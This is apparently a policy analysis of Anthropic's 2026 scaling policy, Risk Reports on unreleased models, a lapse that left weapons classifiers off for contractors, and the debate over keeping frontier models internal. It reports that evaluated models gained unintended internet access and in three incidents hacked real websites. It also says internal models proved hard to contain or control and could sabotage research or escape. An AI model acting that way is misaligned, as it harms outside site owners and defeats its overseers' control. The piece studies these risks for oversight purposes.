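It is not clear whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one model or two under the policy. If they are one, the partners' access falls under public deployment, because the public can use the safer form. If they are two, Mythos 5 is in the same uncertain position as Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls them "two configurations" of a model, which suggests they are one. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had already given two variants their own alignment assessments: a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a version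 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 called Claude Gov.

The arrangement resembles the trusted-user rule in version 2.0. In the current policy, Anthropic still commits to access controls for users exempt from the weapons classifiers, but it makes no similar commitment about cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore again decided at its own discretion who could use Mythos 5 for cybersecurity.

### A Risk Report on models that outsiders cannot use

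The August 2026 Risk Report covered two unreleased models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely inside or outside the company. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

Zvi thought Model 2's lead might be larger for Anthropic's purposes than in general ability. It led by only about a month's progress on an index of overall ability, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suggested that the company might have specialized the model for internal work, or might be holding it back because it was too dangerous or would help competitors.

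The policy probably required the report to cover both models. Under version 3.4, whether an internal model must be covered depends on how it compares with the models in earlier Risk Reports. The only earlier report, from February, covered models only up to Opus 4.6, so even a model no better than Mythos Preview could need to be covered, although Anthropic had already published a long analysis of Mythos Preview elsewhere.

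Model 1 was similar to models that Anthropic had already analyzed publicly, so it would not have triggered the 30-day rule, but Model 2 might have. The report came out exactly 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July, so it met the deadline if Anthropic determined on or after that date that Model 2 posed significantly greater risks.

Anthropic was less sure of its conclusions than before. Axios reported that the company said its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not, and Zvi thought it should next time.

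The report also explained how contractors came to use Claude without weapons classifiers for eleven months. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging on their platforms. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even people seeking the simpler kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

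This is some of the best public evidence about the safeguards on internal use. It shows that Anthropic had a setting that let internal traffic run without blocking or logs, but not how many employees used it or what other controls applied to them. Such a setting may be reasonable for a few trusted testers. It was much riskier for 50,000 strangers, and they could get it without anyone deciding to treat them as insiders.

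Another failure occurred during testing, which alone does not bring a model within the scope of a Risk Report. According to Zvi, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only during a large review of past tests, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. The hacks affected website owners who were not customers, regardless of whether Anthropic had deployed the models.

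### The debate about keeping models inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown them to be hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

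Six days later, Amodei announced the delay in the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The delay fits Anthropic's reply to Axios. If a model might sabotage research or escape, restricting it to Anthropic's own systems leaves it where Anthropic considers the danger greatest.

Keeping a model internal does help against other dangers. Customers can't jailbreak a model they can't access, and a cyberattack tool is safer with a few hundred known users than with millions of unknown ones. But keeping a model internal could also give the company a private advantage. In August, when OpenAI was slowing a release, an analyst told Axios that if Anthropic did not pause internally while its competitors held back, it would most likely be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

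Under version 3.4, keeping models internal would also reduce what Anthropic has to disclose. For example, because a Risk Report has already covered Model 2, Anthropic could leave an equally risky internal successor out of the next report, which is due by mid-February 2027.

Keeping a model internal would also weaken the safety argument for its successor, because there would be no experience from outside the company to draw on. In the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic reasoned that earlier models had been widely used, including for high-stakes work, and that its own staff and outside researchers had looked for signs of dangerous goals and found none. It treated the lack of such signs as evidence that a similar new model was safe. Anthropic already gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was so large.
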